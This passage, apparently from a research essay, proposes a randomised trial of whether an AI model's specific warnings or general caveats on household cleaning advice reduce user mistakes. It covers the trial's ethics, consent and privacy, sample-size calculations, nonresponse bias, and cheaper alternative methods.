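3. The general reminder appears under every household answer. A specific warning, such as "Don't use vinegar on marble or other natural stone", appears only when an answer could lead to one of the listed mistakes.
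4. In all three groups, software marks the answers where a specific warning would apply, whether or not the user sees one.
5. The trial runs for at least four weeks, and the assistant logs follow-up questions and visits to linked sources.
6. A week after each marked answer, the researchers ask what the user cleaned, what they used and what happened. Everyone gets the same questions, which don't mention a warning.
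7. Experts who don't know which group a user was in judge whether the advice was right for that user's situation.

The main outcome would be the share of users who make a listed mistake after receiving a marked answer. The researchers should also count users who reject advice that was right for them. For example, vinegar removes limescale from a steel kettle, so a warning that deters the kettle's owner from using vinegar leaves them worse off.

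This also provides good and bad answers without deliberately misleading anyone. For example, a user who asks how to remove limescale may not mention the surface, and the usual advice to use vinegar will be right for most people and wrong for a few. The assistant will also make some ordinary errors, which the experts can identify.

Researchers should assign users, rather than individual answers, to the groups because a caveat on one answer can affect how someone treats the next, as it may have done in the trial by Kim and colleagues. If each user saw a random mixture of answers with and without caveats, researchers couldn't tell what a consistent policy does, or whether people stop noticing the caveats after three weeks.

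### Withheld warnings, consent and privacy

Leaving out a warning about a serious known danger just to see who gets hurt would be wrong, so this trial tests warnings about marble and wool instead of warfarin. Some users will still damage things that a warning could have saved, so they should know about that risk before joining, and the developer should pay for the damage. An independent committee should be able to end the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

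People may take more care with medicines than with worktops, so results from one may not apply to the other. When the danger is serious, researchers can give everyone the specific warning and vary other things, such as whether a general reminder appears beside it. That would show whether adding "I am not a doctor" makes people less likely to heed a warning about bleeding. Nobody seems to have tested this.

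Getting consent is difficult because users who know that a study is about warnings will look for them. The researchers could tell users that the trial compares ways of presenting household advice, describe the risks and the data they will collect, and explain the exact purpose afterwards. They should get an ethics board's approval for this plan, because they would be withholding part of the truth for a few weeks.

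Following people outside the chat intrudes further on their privacy. The extension that Yazan and colleagues used recorded which pages people opened but not what they did on them. It ran only during the task and let people review the recorded addresses and remove any they didn't want to share. This is a reasonable model, although deleted visits leave gaps in the data. A four-week trial could use the extension with a smaller group of volunteers, and store only the category of each question where the full text isn't needed.

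Most of the behaviour that matters will happen where no software can record it. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants received vouchers for logging their meals daily in a separate app and completing a weekly questionnaire. People will evidently report on their lives for weeks if researchers pay them, but logging every meal may itself change what they eat.

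The household trial requires less reporting from users, but its questions could also change their behaviour. Conner and Norman cite research in which asking people about the regret they might feel changed how closely their behaviour followed their intentions. Someone who has just been asked what they used on their worktop may be more careful next time. To check for this, the researchers could question a random part of each group only at the end and see whether those users made more mistakes. A photograph of the kettle or worktop would help confirm some reports.

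### How many users the trial needs

Suppose that 2% of users who receive a marked answer make a listed mistake within four weeks, and that specific warnings would lower this to 1.5%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of finding one when there is none (the 5% level). The number of users needed in each group is roughly

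n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.02 and 0.015. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 10,800 users per group, or 32,400 for all three. Even with that many users, the researchers would be comparing about 216 mistakes in one group with 162 in another.

They will probably need more, as the table shows.

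| Situation | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone receives a marked answer and replies to the follow-up | 10,800 |
| Stricter test, because two kinds of caveat are each compared with none | 13,100 |
| Stricter test, and only 70% reply | 18,700 |
| Specific warnings (1.5%) compared with a general reminder (1.75%) | 40,100 |
| First situation, but only one user in ten receives a marked answer | 108,000 |

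The fourth row matters most for deciding which caveat to use. A trial large enough to show that specific warnings work better than no caveat can still be far too small to show that they work better than a general reminder.

In the last row, the researchers recruit 108,000 people per group to find 10,800 who ask a relevant question. They should compare only those users, which is possible because the software marks the same kinds of answers in every group. If they included everyone, and the other 90% made the same mistakes at a rate of 2% without asking the assistant, the overall rates would be 2% and 1.95%, and the trial would need about 1.2 million users per group.

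A longer trial needs fewer users only if the warning keeps working. Over eight weeks, the share of users who make a mistake might double to 4% without a warning and 3% with one, and 5,300 users per group would be enough. But if users ignored the warnings in the second month, the rates would be 4% and 3.5%, and the trial would need 22,700 users per group. The researchers should therefore measure the main outcome at four weeks and use the later weeks to see whether the effect fades.

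Recruiting more users is better than collecting many responses from each one, because one person's responses tend to be alike. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of responses per person and r is the correlation between them. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, r was about 0.21 for whether users questioned an answer. At that correlation, ten responses from one person have a design effect of about 2.9, so they give only as much information as about 3.5 independent responses.

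That correlation was measured within single conversations, and people's habits may be more strongly correlated. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants consulted ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. If r were 0.9, ten answers from one person would give barely more information than one. Nobody knows r for harmful actions, so it is safer to count users rather than answers.

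Missing replies are a bigger problem than a small sample, because recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the warning has no effect and 2% of users in both groups make a mistake. Suppose also that 70% of users reply, but the rate falls to 50% among those who made the mistake despite being warned, perhaps because they are embarrassed. The researchers would then find mistakes among 2% of the unwarned users who replied and 1.4% of the warned ones, so the warning would appear to prevent more than a quarter of the mistakes.

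Most users in the Koko trial of crisis referrals never answered the later questions. All 45 participants in the study by Elangovan and colleagues completed the follow-up survey, but they were all that remained of 134 eligible people, and each could earn up to $105 in total. Paying 32,400 people that much would cost about $3.4 million. The household trial requires less of participants and could pay them less, but researchers should still make an extra effort to reach a random sample of those who don't reply, to see whether they differ from those who do.

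### Cheaper methods

A developer can learn a good deal before paying for a trial of this size.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes (short imaginary situations) | Which wordings people understand and prefer | Whether people would notice or obey them |
| Simulated tasks | How a caveat changes decisions about good and bad answers | How people act when the stakes are real, or after weeks of caveats |
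| Conversation logs | What users type after a caveat | What they do outside the chat, or whether the caveat caused their reply |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Whether behaviour changed when the caveats did | Whether something else caused the change |

Vignettes help researchers remove bad wordings, but they easily mislead about effectiveness. Todkar acknowledges that the survey of 52 people didn't measure whether they had noticed or read the disclaimer, and recommends tracking eye movements, reading time and checking in future studies. Without these measures, a low rating for a disclaimer's influence could mean that people read it and weren't persuaded, or that they never saw it.

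Simulated tasks are the best of the cheap methods because researchers know which answers are wrong and can assign caveats at random. They also need far fewer people when the outcome is common. Detecting a rise in checking from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 users per group, a tenth as many as for the rare mistake. But researchers may choose to measure checking because it is cheap, and then describe a rise in checking as if it were a fall in harm.

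Conversation logs cover a huge number of real questions, but they miss users who leave without replying. Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user replied to it, and their records didn't show whether users had clicked on a source. The AI model that sorted the replies also made some errors. A person reviewed a sample of the replies it had labelled as checking and found that 89% of the labels were correct, but nobody measured how much checking the model had missed.

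Whenever a new model uses more or fewer caveats, one can compare what users do before and after its release. For example, when Qwen models largely stopped stating that they were an AI or not a doctor, the developer could have looked at whether users checked answers less. But a new model may also be more accurate, which would give users less reason to check.

If a new model drops the caveats, it would help to compare the change in users' behavior on questions that used to carry them with the change on questions that never did. Suppose the share of users who open a source falls from 12% to 9% on health questions, which lost their caveats, and from 11% to 9% on cooking questions, which never had any (these figures are invented). Removing the caveats might then account for only one point of the three-point drop on health questions, and even that assumes the new model improved equally on both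 subjects. A developer could avoid this assumption by first removing the caveats for a random half of users.
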